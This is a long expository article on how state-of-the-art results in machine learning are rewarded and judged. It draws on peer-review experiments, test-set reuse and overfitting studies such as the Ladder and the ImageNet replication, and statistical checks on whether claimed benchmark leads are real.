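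A state-of-the-art result doesn't guarantee good reviews. The published version of the paper on ELMo, a method for representing words in context, improved the state of the art on six language tasks. Rogers and Augenstein recall that ICLR's reviewers had given the paper low scores before it won an award at another conference in 2018.

### Shortcuts in real reviews

Rogers and Augenstein based their list on their own experience and other people's complaints. It later became part of the guidelines for ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles reviewing for ACL and related conferences, and this gave researchers categories to look for. In *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for these categories in 684 of the system's reviews from 2022, which covered 476 papers.

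They had GPT-4 pull out passages from the "weaknesses" section of each review that might dismiss a paper on superficial grounds. It found 1,776, most of them a single sentence long. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience then sorted 500 of these by type, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements. The most common type was a request for extra experiments that didn't say why the paper needed them. Complaints about novelty and language errors came next, so "not state of the art" was not among the top three.

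Purkayastha and colleagues used a language model trained on such labels to sort the other 1,276 passages. Requests for extra experiments were again the most common, but "not state of the art" and "not novel" were more common than in the first set. Chance or the change of labeller is a more likely cause of the difference than the one they suggest, which is that fast progress quickly makes records obsolete. Fast progress can't explain the difference because both sets of passages came from the same year's reviews.

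The labels are rough. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between labellers, is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The students' kappa was 0.31 in the first round and 0.52 in the third, after the team had improved the instructions and added examples. When one of the labellers checked 100 of the model's labels, kappa was 0.56.

Some reviewers write that a paper fails to beat the best result, but they more often cite other weaknesses. Records probably matter more than this suggests, because a reviewer who is disappointed by a score may instead ask for another experiment or call the method incremental. The team also looked only at weaknesses, so its data would not show when a reviewer liked a paper because it set a record.

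### Two committees, one paper

Peer review involves a great deal of chance, which makes any effect of a state-of-the-art result harder to detect. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS picked 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two committees' decisions on the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out.

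The committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23.0%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so if both had chosen at random they would have disagreed about

$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 = 35.1\%$$

The reviewing was better than a lottery, but not by much. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with an expected 77% in a lottery. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite conclusions, each unanimously.

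Many of the disputed papers were close calls. Disagreement drops to 16.0% if two verdicts count as agreeing whenever a committee marked its decision as one that could go either way. The committees agreed least about which papers were the very best. One recommended 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A smaller NeurIPS experiment in 2014 found about the same level of disagreement over acceptance, so the conference's growth does not seem to have increased it.

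A state-of-the-art result can improve a paper's chance of acceptance and still often not be enough. If it raised that chance from 25% to 35%, which would be a large effect, committees would still reject most papers with such a result. It probably matters most for borderline papers, where persuading one more reviewer can change the outcome.

The noise in reviewing also makes personal stories about state-of-the-art results weaker evidence. *The obsession with SOTA needs to stop*, a blog post by the machine learning researcher Beckham, calls rejection for failing to beat the state of the art "a very common trope". Reviewers may well have given that reason, but another committee might have accepted the same paper with the same scores, or rejected it for lack of novelty, which is another of Beckham's complaints. Authors are also biased judges of their own papers. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, the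 median author put a paper's chance of acceptance at about 70%, when the true rate was about 26%.

### Looking for the effect of a record

The most direct evidence is old and small. In *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) trained simple programs to predict whether ICLR had accepted a paper in 2017, using features such as title length and whether certain words appeared in the abstract. The best program was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for always guessing "reject". Removing the feature for whether the abstract contained "state-of-the-art" lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points.

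This is weak evidence that the phrase was related to acceptance. The team set aside about 5% of each collection for testing. For ICLR's 427 submissions, that is about 21 papers, so a single paper can change the result by nearly five percentage points. Removing a feature also shows only whether it helped the program make predictions, so the phrase could have been a sign of either acceptance or rejection.

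Kang and colleagues also correlated reviewers' overall recommendations with their ratings of particular qualities, using volunteered reviews from ACL 2017. The correlation was 0.59 for substance (the amount of work in a paper), 0.42 for clarity, 0.15 for meaningful comparison with other work, and 0.08 for originality. The reviewers did not rate whether a paper set a record, but at that conference they seem to have responded more to a thorough, readable paper than to how it compared with its rivals.

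*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) comes closest to a null result. The researchers looked for phrases that were unusually common in the accepted papers at a major language conference. The nine examples they published point to recent references, mathematics, appendices, significance tests and promises to release code. None is about the state of the art, but this means little because the researchers chose the examples by hand and could not publish the phrases typical of rejected papers.

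*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) later trained far larger models to make the same prediction, using 25,000 anonymised ICLR submissions, half of them accepted and half rejected. The best model used images of the pages, including the figures and results tables, and predicted 68% of decisions correctly on papers from 2025 and 2026, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well on papers that reviewers had rated very high or very low, but little better than chance on those in the middle.

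No predictor could be right every time, because committees often disagree. Konan and colleagues estimated the limit by assuming that each paper has its own probability $p$ of acceptance, so that two committees disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$. They then fitted a distribution of $p$ to the NeurIPS figures. Under that distribution, someone who knew every paper's $p$ would still be right only about 80% of the time on an equal mix of accepted and rejected papers. They call this a loose estimate because it rests on one experiment at a different conference.

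*PaperScorer* did not isolate the effect of a state-of-the-art result, but the model's input included the claims in the abstract and the bold figures in the tables. If a claimed record determined most decisions, a model trained on 25,000 papers should have learned this and done better than 68%. The results are compatible with a smaller effect, or with one limited to some kinds of paper.

### Citations and jobs

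Records should attract citations, because anyone who wants to beat one has to compare their method with the one that holds it, and will normally cite the paper. The available studies offer only indirect evidence of this. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found that machine learning papers with more tables tended to receive more citations, as did papers whose results other people could reproduce. One hypothesis is that tables make it easy for later authors to reuse the numbers. If so, a paper can gain citations by being a convenient baseline, even if it never held a record.

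*Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports that at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, papers with official code averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it. This is a correlation, and well-funded groups may be more likely both to release code and to set records. A study of records and citations would have to separate the effect of setting a record from that of releasing code.

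Citations take time to build up. *Automated Early Leaderboard Generation From Comparative Tables* (2018), which describes how to build leaderboards from the results tables in papers, suggests that the papers with the latest records may overtake older papers in citations once a field settles down. In a fast-moving field, someone may break a record before the paper that set it has gathered many citations.

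Committees also honour rather different papers from the ones researchers go on to cite. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchStudio-Idea*, gathered 1,014 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had chosen for talks between 2021 and 2025, along with 260 of the most cited papers from the same conferences. Only 49 papers were in both groups, though that is far more than the roughly 11 that committees would have picked at random, going by Oh's counts of accepted papers. Some of the overlap may exist because a talk brings a paper extra readers.

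Zhao and colleagues also used language models to sort papers by the kind of idea behind them. Papers that question an assumption and build on the answer made up 19.5% of the classified talks, but 6.4% of the most cited papers. Papers that combine different kinds of input, such as images and text, in a shared representation made up 6.2% of the talks and 17.4% of the most cited papers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that committees tend to favour insight into a problem's structure, while other researchers cite things they can use.

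The sorting is tentative, because the main method left nearly half the papers unclassified, and it does not identify which papers set records. But it suggests that papers are accepted and cited for somewhat different reasons. A record might impress a committee but bring few citations if nobody can use the method, as happened in a way with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize.

Rogers and Augenstein write that almost every hiring and grant committee expects papers from venues with low acceptance rates, because people outside a specialty use selectivity as a sign of quality. They say it would take "extremely brave" students to graduate without a respectable publication record. On this account, a state-of-the-art result helps a career mostly by helping a paper get into a selective conference. Exceptions like the AlexNet team show how much a famous result can earn, but they are little evidence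 of what a doctoral student gains from a half-point improvement on a benchmark.

### Is it the main route to recognition?

For most of the field, the counts show only that a state-of-the-art result is a common route to publication. Thousands of accepted papers a year mention the state of the art in their abstracts, and reviewers sometimes criticise papers in writing for falling short of it. The stronger claim, that it is the main route, rests largely on what researchers say about their own field. Their testimony deserves some weight because they review papers as well as submit them. For instance, Oh says that reviewers routinely ask for comparisons with the state of the art however modestly authors describe their results, and that authors who hedge are at a disadvantage.

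The testimony that a state-of-the-art result helps an author is most believable for papers that propose a new method for a task with an established benchmark. Even for those papers, the size of the advantage is unknown. It could be large, or it could be smaller than the effect of which reviewers a paper gets.

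## Why has competition on public test sets worked as well as it has?

Machine learning has advanced quickly in the forty years since its researchers began to compete for records, although statisticians would have warned them against this. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Textbooks tell researchers to use a test set only once, at the end, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and ran tens of thousands of models on the popular ones.

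### Cheap comparisons and shared code

Bill Highleyman's punch cards from around 1960 show the practical advantages of a shared test. When Woody Bledsoe saw how badly his method had done on them, he asked Highleyman for the data. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Bledsoe tuned his method and still got about 60% of the test characters wrong. He said that Highleyman's 50 alphabets were too few to learn from, and that 1,000 might be enough. Chao Kong Chow, at the computer company Burroughs, then used Bledsoe's split of the data and cut the error to 41.7%. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7% and found that people reading the characters got 15.7% wrong.

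These groups had different employers and used different methods, but anyone could see which was ahead and how far the programs fell short of human readers. The tests in DARPA's speech programme later made such comparisons routine, and Kenneth Church called the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof".

The statistician David Donoho makes the most ambitious case for the practice in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He argues that progress speeds up when researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on a public leaderboard. He calls this combination "frictionless reproducibility" and thinks a field needs all three. Someone who hears about a new result can then repeat the experiment within minutes, change one piece, and post the altered version for the next person.

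On this view, the success of neural networks was partly luck. Donoho points out that earlier challenges had raised older techniques from poor to human-level performance at recognizing faces, fingerprints and voices. He thinks another method could have taken AlexNet's place in 2012 and set off a similar run of improvements.

The earlier challenges are good evidence that competition can work without neural networks. The claim about 2012 is weaker, because Donoho defends it by pointing to the billions of dollars that companies would have spent on whichever method won, and that spending is a different cause from shared code. He also roughly estimates that the world's computing capacity grew about 10,000-fold after smartphones arrived. So it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from sharing and competition.

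Many people could take part because some benchmarks needed little computing. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on it. Researchers often looked for a promising design on CIFAR-10 before trying it on ImageNet, which needed far more computing.

### Why the test sets should have worn out

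Easy testing creates a risk that a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart called "training on the testing data". This can happen even when no test example enters the training set. A researcher who repeatedly changes a program in response to its test score will keep some changes that suit only those particular examples. The score then overstates how well the program would do on new examples, a problem known as overfitting to the test set.

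The size of the danger depends on whether the researcher looks at the scores along the way. Suppose first that someone fixes $k$ models in advance and runs them all on $n$ test examples. Let $\hat{R}(f_i)$ be the test error of model $f_i$ and $R(f_i)$ its true error, the one it would have on an unlimited supply of similar examples. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard limit on the chance that any of the $k$ scores is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$:

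$$\Pr\left\{\max_{i \le k}\,|\hat{R}(f_i) - R(f_i)| > \varepsilon\right\} \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

For 10,000 examples, 1,000 models and 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40{,}000}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.023$$

All 1,000 scores are then within about 2.3 percentage points of their true values. Because the number of models, $k$, is inside a logarithm, a million models would raise the margin only to 3.0 points.

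If the researcher chooses each model after seeing the earlier scores, the error in the worst case grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. For the same numbers, that is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32 points, ignoring a constant factor. The error can grow this fast because the researcher could have ended up testing so many different models. Each score can take $n+1$ values, and each value can lead to a different next model, so $k$ rounds allow for something like $(n+1)^k$ models. The logarithm of that number is $k\log(n+1)$, which grows in proportion to $k$ rather than $\log k$.

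Blum and Hardt describe an attack that does this kind of damage without any knowledge of the task. The attacker answers a set of yes-or-no questions at random many times and keeps the lists of answers that the leaderboard scores as at least half right. Purely by luck, these lists are very slightly better than chance on these questions. A majority vote among them combines these small advantages into a larger one.

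The table shows this calculation for 10,000 questions. The last column estimates how far the vote would score above the 50% expected from random answers.

| Models tried | Margin if fixed in advance (points, 95% confidence) | $\sqrt{k/n}$ (points, before constants) | Undeserved gain from the attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 32 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 100 | 21 |

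The attack does less harm than the formula alone implies, but an attacker who only guesses would still score about 71% after 10,000 tries. If ordinary research resembled this attack, popular test sets would have become useless years ago.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard to resist such attacks. Their Ladder keeps the lowest error announced so far, $R_{t-1}$, and compares each new submission $f_t$ with it:

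$$R_t = \begin{cases} \hat{R}(f_t), \text{ rounded to a multiple of } \eta & \text{if } \hat{R}(f_t) < R_{t-1} - \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An entrant who beats the old best score by more than the margin $\eta$ learns the new score. Everyone else sees the old best again and can't tell how far they fell short. With a margin of one percentage point, the error can fall by that much only about 100 times, so the leaderboard shows at most about 100 new scores, however many models people submit. The random guesser learns very little, because the leaderboard no longer reveals which lists were slightly lucky.

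Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error in reporting the best model's score so far grows no faster than about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of test examples. This guarantee is loose, but extra submissions barely weaken it. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the bound is 12 percentage points for 1,000 submissions and 13 for a million.

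They also tested the Ladder by running the attack against 4,000 hidden labels. An ordinary leaderboard gave heavily inflated scores, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range that chance would produce. They then replayed 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it can prevent inflated scores comes from the attack.

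*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives another method for reusing a test set many times with a guarantee against overfitting. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) uses randomness to tighten the Ladder's guarantee. But these methods can't explain why the old test sets lasted, because most benchmarks still report plain scores and researchers often have the test answers on their own computers.

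Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may behave as though a Ladder were in place. Someone who only checks whether a new model is well above the previous best, and drops it if not, uses about as much information as the Ladder would release. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls this the leaderboard principle and links it to publication, where researchers need to beat the state of the art and so publish only clear improvements. If this is right, rewarding state-of-the-art results has helped to protect test sets from overfitting.

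This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because researchers commonly tune model settings directly on the test set and are free to respond to gains much smaller than those the Ladder would report.

### A second ImageNet

The best way to find out how much researchers have overfitted to a test set is to make a new one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), after nearly ten years of intense competition on both. They modeled their new ImageNet test set on the images that most papers had used for both development and testing, so they were checking for overfitting to a test set that researchers had made no effort to protect.

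They took photographs from Flickr, the original source, and from about the same years. As ImageNet's makers had done, they showed online workers grids of 48 images and asked them to pick out those that belonged to a given category. They mixed in some of the original images for comparison, recorded the share of workers who selected each image, and chose ten new images per category with a spread of selection rates similar to that of the originals. This gave them 10,000 new images, on which they ran models from the previous decade.

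Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points. The table shows some of the models, with their ranks among all those tested. Accuracy counts only a model's first guess. The last row is a method from before neural networks became dominant.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
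| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

Recht and colleagues equate the loss to about five years of progress. Chance can't account for it, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one point. Overfitting would be the natural suspect, but the newer models had the most opportunity to overfit, so they should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. AlexNet was 26.4 points behind the best model on the old images and 28.2 behind the best on the new ones. Across all the models, the relationship was close to a straight line:

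$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

A slope above 1 means that a one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new test. The slope was 1.69 on CIFAR-10, where researchers had probably done more tuning because experiments took little compute.

The most likely cause of the drop is that the new images were a little harder. When Recht and colleagues chose only the images that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found bias in how the original study had matched selection rates. After they measured the rates again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

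The new test could not rule out that years of competition had inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the line would look just as straight. This kind of overfitting would not change the order of the models. Kaggle's contests are a better check for it, because Kaggle splits the hidden data in two, shows entrants their scores on one part and uses the other part once, for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two rankings in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

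### Similar models, similar mistakes

Researchers seem to have overfitted so little partly because their models are so alike. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, took 66 ImageNet models and measured how often each pair was right or wrong about the same images. If two models with error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ made their mistakes independently, they would match on a share

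$$\mu_1\mu_2 + (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2)$$

of the images, which averages 62% for these models. The real average was 85%. When two models make nearly the same mistakes, a test set that happens to flatter one will flatter the other too, so testing both adds little risk of being fooled. The random guesser's lists, by contrast, have almost nothing in common.

ImageNet's size also helps. Mania and colleagues calculate that if researchers had fixed their models in advance, its 50,000 test images would have been enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, even without accounting for similarity between models. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that a test with many possible answers is harder to overfit than one with two.

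This evidence does not show that reusing test sets is safe in general. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reviews much of it and concludes that knowledge of test results can still create a gap between measured and true performance, to varying degrees. The evidence also comes mostly from image classification and Kaggle contests, and Hardt or his collaborators produced a large part of it.

### Rankings outlast scores

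Hardt concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models rather than their scores. In 2018, the best program got 83% of ImageNet photographs right. That score was a badly misleading guide to accuracy on the new photographs, but ResNet-152 still did better than VGG-19 on them.

Model rankings often hold under much bigger changes as well. Hardt reports that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, even though CIFAR-10's images are tiny. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main model architectures of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

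This is a good defence of how reviewers use records, since a state-of-the-art claim is a claim about rank. It works best for large gaps, because small leads are often noise. PNASNet and NASNet-A, for example, were 0.4 points apart on the original images and swapped places on the new ones.

The defence also fails for some research problems. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of opinions, the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho calls benchmark competition "completely broken" for methods meant to cope with data unlike their training data, because designers know what the unfamiliar test data look like and can choose a method to suit them.

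### Language models with unknown training data

The ImageNet results depend on every model having learned from the same training set. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, and outsiders usually don't know what those collections contain. They may include the test questions or others very like them. The Ladder doesn't prevent this, because it only limits what people learn from their scores.

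Hardt compares the problem to an exam taken by two students, the weaker of whom has crammed for it. If one company's training text happened to contain more exam-style questions, its model could come first without being better at anything else. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Intervention* treats this as a question of cause and effect, since a higher score on a reasoning test may come from better reasoning or from training problems that resembled the test.

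To reduce the advantage of models that have already seen many examples of a task, Hardt proposes briefly training every model on the same examples of that task before the test. This further training, called fine-tuning, takes far less computation than retraining every model from scratch. But researchers must be able to fine-tune every model in the comparison, which is difficult when a company keeps its model private.

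Language models also do many tasks, so their benchmarks often combine many tests into one ranking. Hardt likens this to an election in which each test is a voter, and warns that adding a weak candidate can change who wins. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tests, and the benchmark ranks models by their average position. A comes first, with an average of 1.33 against B's 1.67. If two weak models join and finish behind both A and B on the first two tests but between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth on the third test. Its average rises to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed.

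A plain average of scores, like GLUE's, avoids this problem, but many benchmarks combine models' rankings or win rates instead. According to Hardt, such benchmarks become more sensitive to irrelevant changes as their tasks become more varied. The stable rankings of the ImageNet years are therefore weak evidence that today's language model rankings are stable.

Finally, Hardt worries that researchers are running out of people who can mark the strongest models' answers. Other models can do the marking, but they tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a few human-marked answers. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the model marking it, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

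### What a reliable ranking leaves open

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish between the claims that people base on benchmark results. The narrowest is that one model would make fewer errors than another on new examples from the same source, and the statistics in this section support such claims. A claim about other collections of photographs needs evidence that the result carries over, which ImageNot and similar tests provide. To claim progress in image recognition as a whole, researchers must also argue that the benchmark's categories are a fair sample of what "image recognition" covers.

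ImageNet's choice of categories is debatable. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that 118 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds and only three are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Nobody seems to know exactly why ImageNet's makers settled on this list. A new test set made in the same way, with the same categories, would confirm the old ranking but would not test whether the categories were a good choice.

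A larger or fresher test set does not help establish whether a task deserves the effort. Neither does Donoho's argument about why a field moves fast once its members have agreed on a challenge, because it applies to any challenge.

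## How often is a claimed record a real improvement?

Nobody has measured how often claimed records are real improvements across machine learning as a whole. That would require taking a random sample of papers that claim records and repeating their experiments on fresh data, with every rival method tuned as much as the new one. Researchers have instead studied specific ways a record can mislead. A model may lead on average because of one unusual dataset, or it may lead because its makers tried many versions and reported the luckiest, or because the old method it beat was set up badly.

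The closest thing to a general figure comes from Oh, who compared the leading models on ten benchmarks. In about half of the comparisons, the model with the better average lacked at least one property that readers may expect of a state-of-the-art model. A model can lack one of these properties and still be better on average, so this doesn't mean that half of all records are false.

### Three checks on a lead

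When a benchmark covers several datasets, researchers usually average each model's scores and rank the models by that average. Oh thinks readers take "state of the art" to mean more than first place in such a ranking. They may assume that the lead is sizeable, that the model wins on most of the datasets, and that a slightly different choice of datasets would not have changed the winner.

Oh turns these assumptions into three simple checks. Let A be the model with the higher average, B its rival, and $\delta_i$ the number of points by which A beats B on dataset $i$, which is negative where A loses. There are $k$ datasets. The effect size compares A's average lead with how much the lead varies between datasets:

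$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\bar{\delta}}{\text{standard deviation of the } \delta_i}$$

The win rate is the share of datasets on which A does better:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{number of datasets with } \delta_i > 0}{k}$$

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the datasets that someone could remove to wipe out A's lead:

$$\text{breakdown point} = \frac{1}{k}\,\min\{|S| : \text{A's average without the datasets in } S \text{ is no higher than B's}\}$$

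Oh calls a comparison fragile if the effect size is 0.2 or less, the win rate is 60% or less, or the breakdown point is 0.2 or less.

Suppose B scores 80 on each of five datasets, while A scores 79 on four of them and 90 on the fifth. A has the higher average, 81.2 to 80, and could claim the record. Its lead averages 1.2 points with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the effect size is 0.24, which narrowly passes. But A wins on only one dataset in five, far below the required 60%. Without that dataset, A would average 79 and lose, so the breakdown point is one in five, or exactly 0.2, which also fails.

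The name "effect size" is a little misleading here, because the check doesn't test whether a lead is large enough to matter. A model that was 0.1 points better on every dataset would have an infinite effect size, since its lead would never vary. If A's leads followed a bell curve, the breakdown check would also be stricter than the win-rate check, requiring an effect size of about 0.35 rather than about 0.25.

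### Results on ten benchmarks

Oh applied the checks to public results available at the end of 2025. The ten benchmarks come from seven leaderboards, because one leaderboard for tabular data supplied three and one for forecasting supplied two. On each benchmark, Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models, or all 14 for forecasting. The table gives the percentage of pairs that failed.

| Benchmark | Scores averaged | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
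|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 |
| TabArena, predicting numbers | 13 | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 |
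| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

Of the 1,702 pairs, 891 (52%) failed at least one check. The thresholds don't explain much of this. When Oh lowered the required win rate to a bare majority, between 35% and 75% of pairs still failed, depending on the benchmark.

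Failures were most common near the top, where people claim records. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the best ten models failed, compared with 20% among the best 60. The top two models were only 0.07 percentage points apart. But not all of Oh's pairs compare a record with the result it replaced. Nobody would present the 14th model as an advance on the 17th, for example.

Oh also argues that larger benchmarks would not solve the problem, because the failure rate on HELM MMLU was 30% with seven subjects and 39% with all 57. This is to be expected, because the checks measure how much a lead varies between subjects, and testing more subjects doesn't reduce that variation. It does make the average lead more certain, so a lead can be quite certain on average and still fail one of Oh's checks. The Wilcoxon test, a standard significance test, found a difference in 75% of model pairs on HELM MMLU,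 but in fewer than 10% of pairs on the two benchmarks with only eight datasets.

The two forecasting rows cover the same 14 models and the same data, and differ only in the error metric. Mean absolute error averages the size of the misses, while mean squared error squares each miss first, so large misses count for far more. Suppose one model misses by 2 on each of ten forecasts, and another misses by 1 on nine and by 8 on the tenth. The second model has a lower mean absolute error (1.7 versus 2) but a higher mean squared error (7.3 versus 4). In Oh's comparison, switching from absolute to squared error raised the failure rate from 62% to 75%, because a single unusual dataset could dominate the average.

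### Is the average enough?

Oh accepts that averages help people find good models, but denies that an average alone justifies a claim of superiority. Even people who only want to choose a model may need more than the average. Someone who wants a model for chemistry tutoring, for instance, might pick the leader on MMLU and find it weak at chemistry.

The objection is reasonable for users whose work resembles the benchmark. If a user's tasks were an equal mix of the five datasets in the example, A would give more right answers than B, and its losses on four datasets would hardly matter. But a researcher deciding whether to build on A's method needs to know where it helps. The scores suggest that it helps a lot with one kind of data and does slight harm elsewhere, which the average conceals.

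For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. Nearly all of them distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, and seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model. The language researchers felt pressure to compare their work with the state of the art, while those in human-computer interaction, systems and privacy felt none. Eight people recruited largely through one university can't represent the field, but their answers fit the idea that rankings matter more to researchers when they write papers than when they choose tools.

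Win rates are also harder to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of MMLU's 57 subjects a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. The median was 16 subjects when the leaderboard ranked models by average score, and 44.5 when it ranked them by average win rate against all the others. The disadvantage of win rates is that adding a weak model can change which model ranks first, as a weak new candidate can change the winner in Hardt's comparison with elections. Oh's version avoids this because it compares only two models at a time.

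### The best of twenty equal models

Luck affects every test score, even on a single dataset. Suppose a model would answer 80% of an unlimited supply of questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, its score has a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points. Now suppose a team trains 20 versions of the model, all exactly this good, and reports the one with the highest test score. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value on average. The team would report about 82.4%, an apparent gain of 2.4 points, without having improved anything.

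Real versions of a model make many of the same mistakes, as the ImageNet models did, and this shrinks the gain. Only the questions that some versions get right and others get wrong can make one version look better than another. For scores with correlation $\rho$ between any two versions, the expected gain is

$$1.87\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If two such versions made mistakes independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the questions. If that figure is 90% instead, the correlation is about 0.69 and the gain from picking the best of 20 falls to 1.3 points. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of versions.

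| Versions tested | Undeserved gain, independent mistakes (points) | Undeserved gain, 90% matching answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Even the smaller gain can set a record. First and second place on LiveBench were 1.0 points apart in Oh's data. A team can avoid the problem by choosing between versions on separate validation data and running only the chosen one on the test set.

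A team can also produce lucky and unlucky versions without meaning to. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its parameters and the order of the training examples. Researchers control these choices with a number called a seed, and the same program with a different seed will usually get a slightly different score.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured such differences on five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. They varied one source of randomness at a time and trained each model 200 times. The choice of examples in the training and test data caused the most variance, and the starting values generally caused less than half as much. They also repeated the search for good settings 20 times, with up to 200 trials in each search. On average, this caused about as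 much variance as the starting values.

Bouthillier and colleagues then compared the total variation with published results listed on Papers with Code. The variation was about as large as the typical gap between successive records, and some records did not differ significantly from the ones they replaced. A paper that reports one run of each method can therefore rank the methods in the wrong order even if no one did anything improper.

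Bouthillier and colleagues propose varying as many of the random choices as possible and measuring how often the new method beats the old one in a single run. According to Oh, they recommend claiming an improvement only if it wins at least 75% of the time. Oh cites that figure to show that a 60% win rate is lenient, but the two percentages measure different things, because Bouthillier and colleagues count wins across repeated runs and Oh counts them across datasets.

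### Choosing the datasets

Authors also choose which datasets to report, and this can matter as much as the choice of model. In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues used the phrase "benchmark lottery" for the way rankings depend on the choice of tasks. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured how far an author could exploit this in forecasting, where papers typically use three to six datasets.

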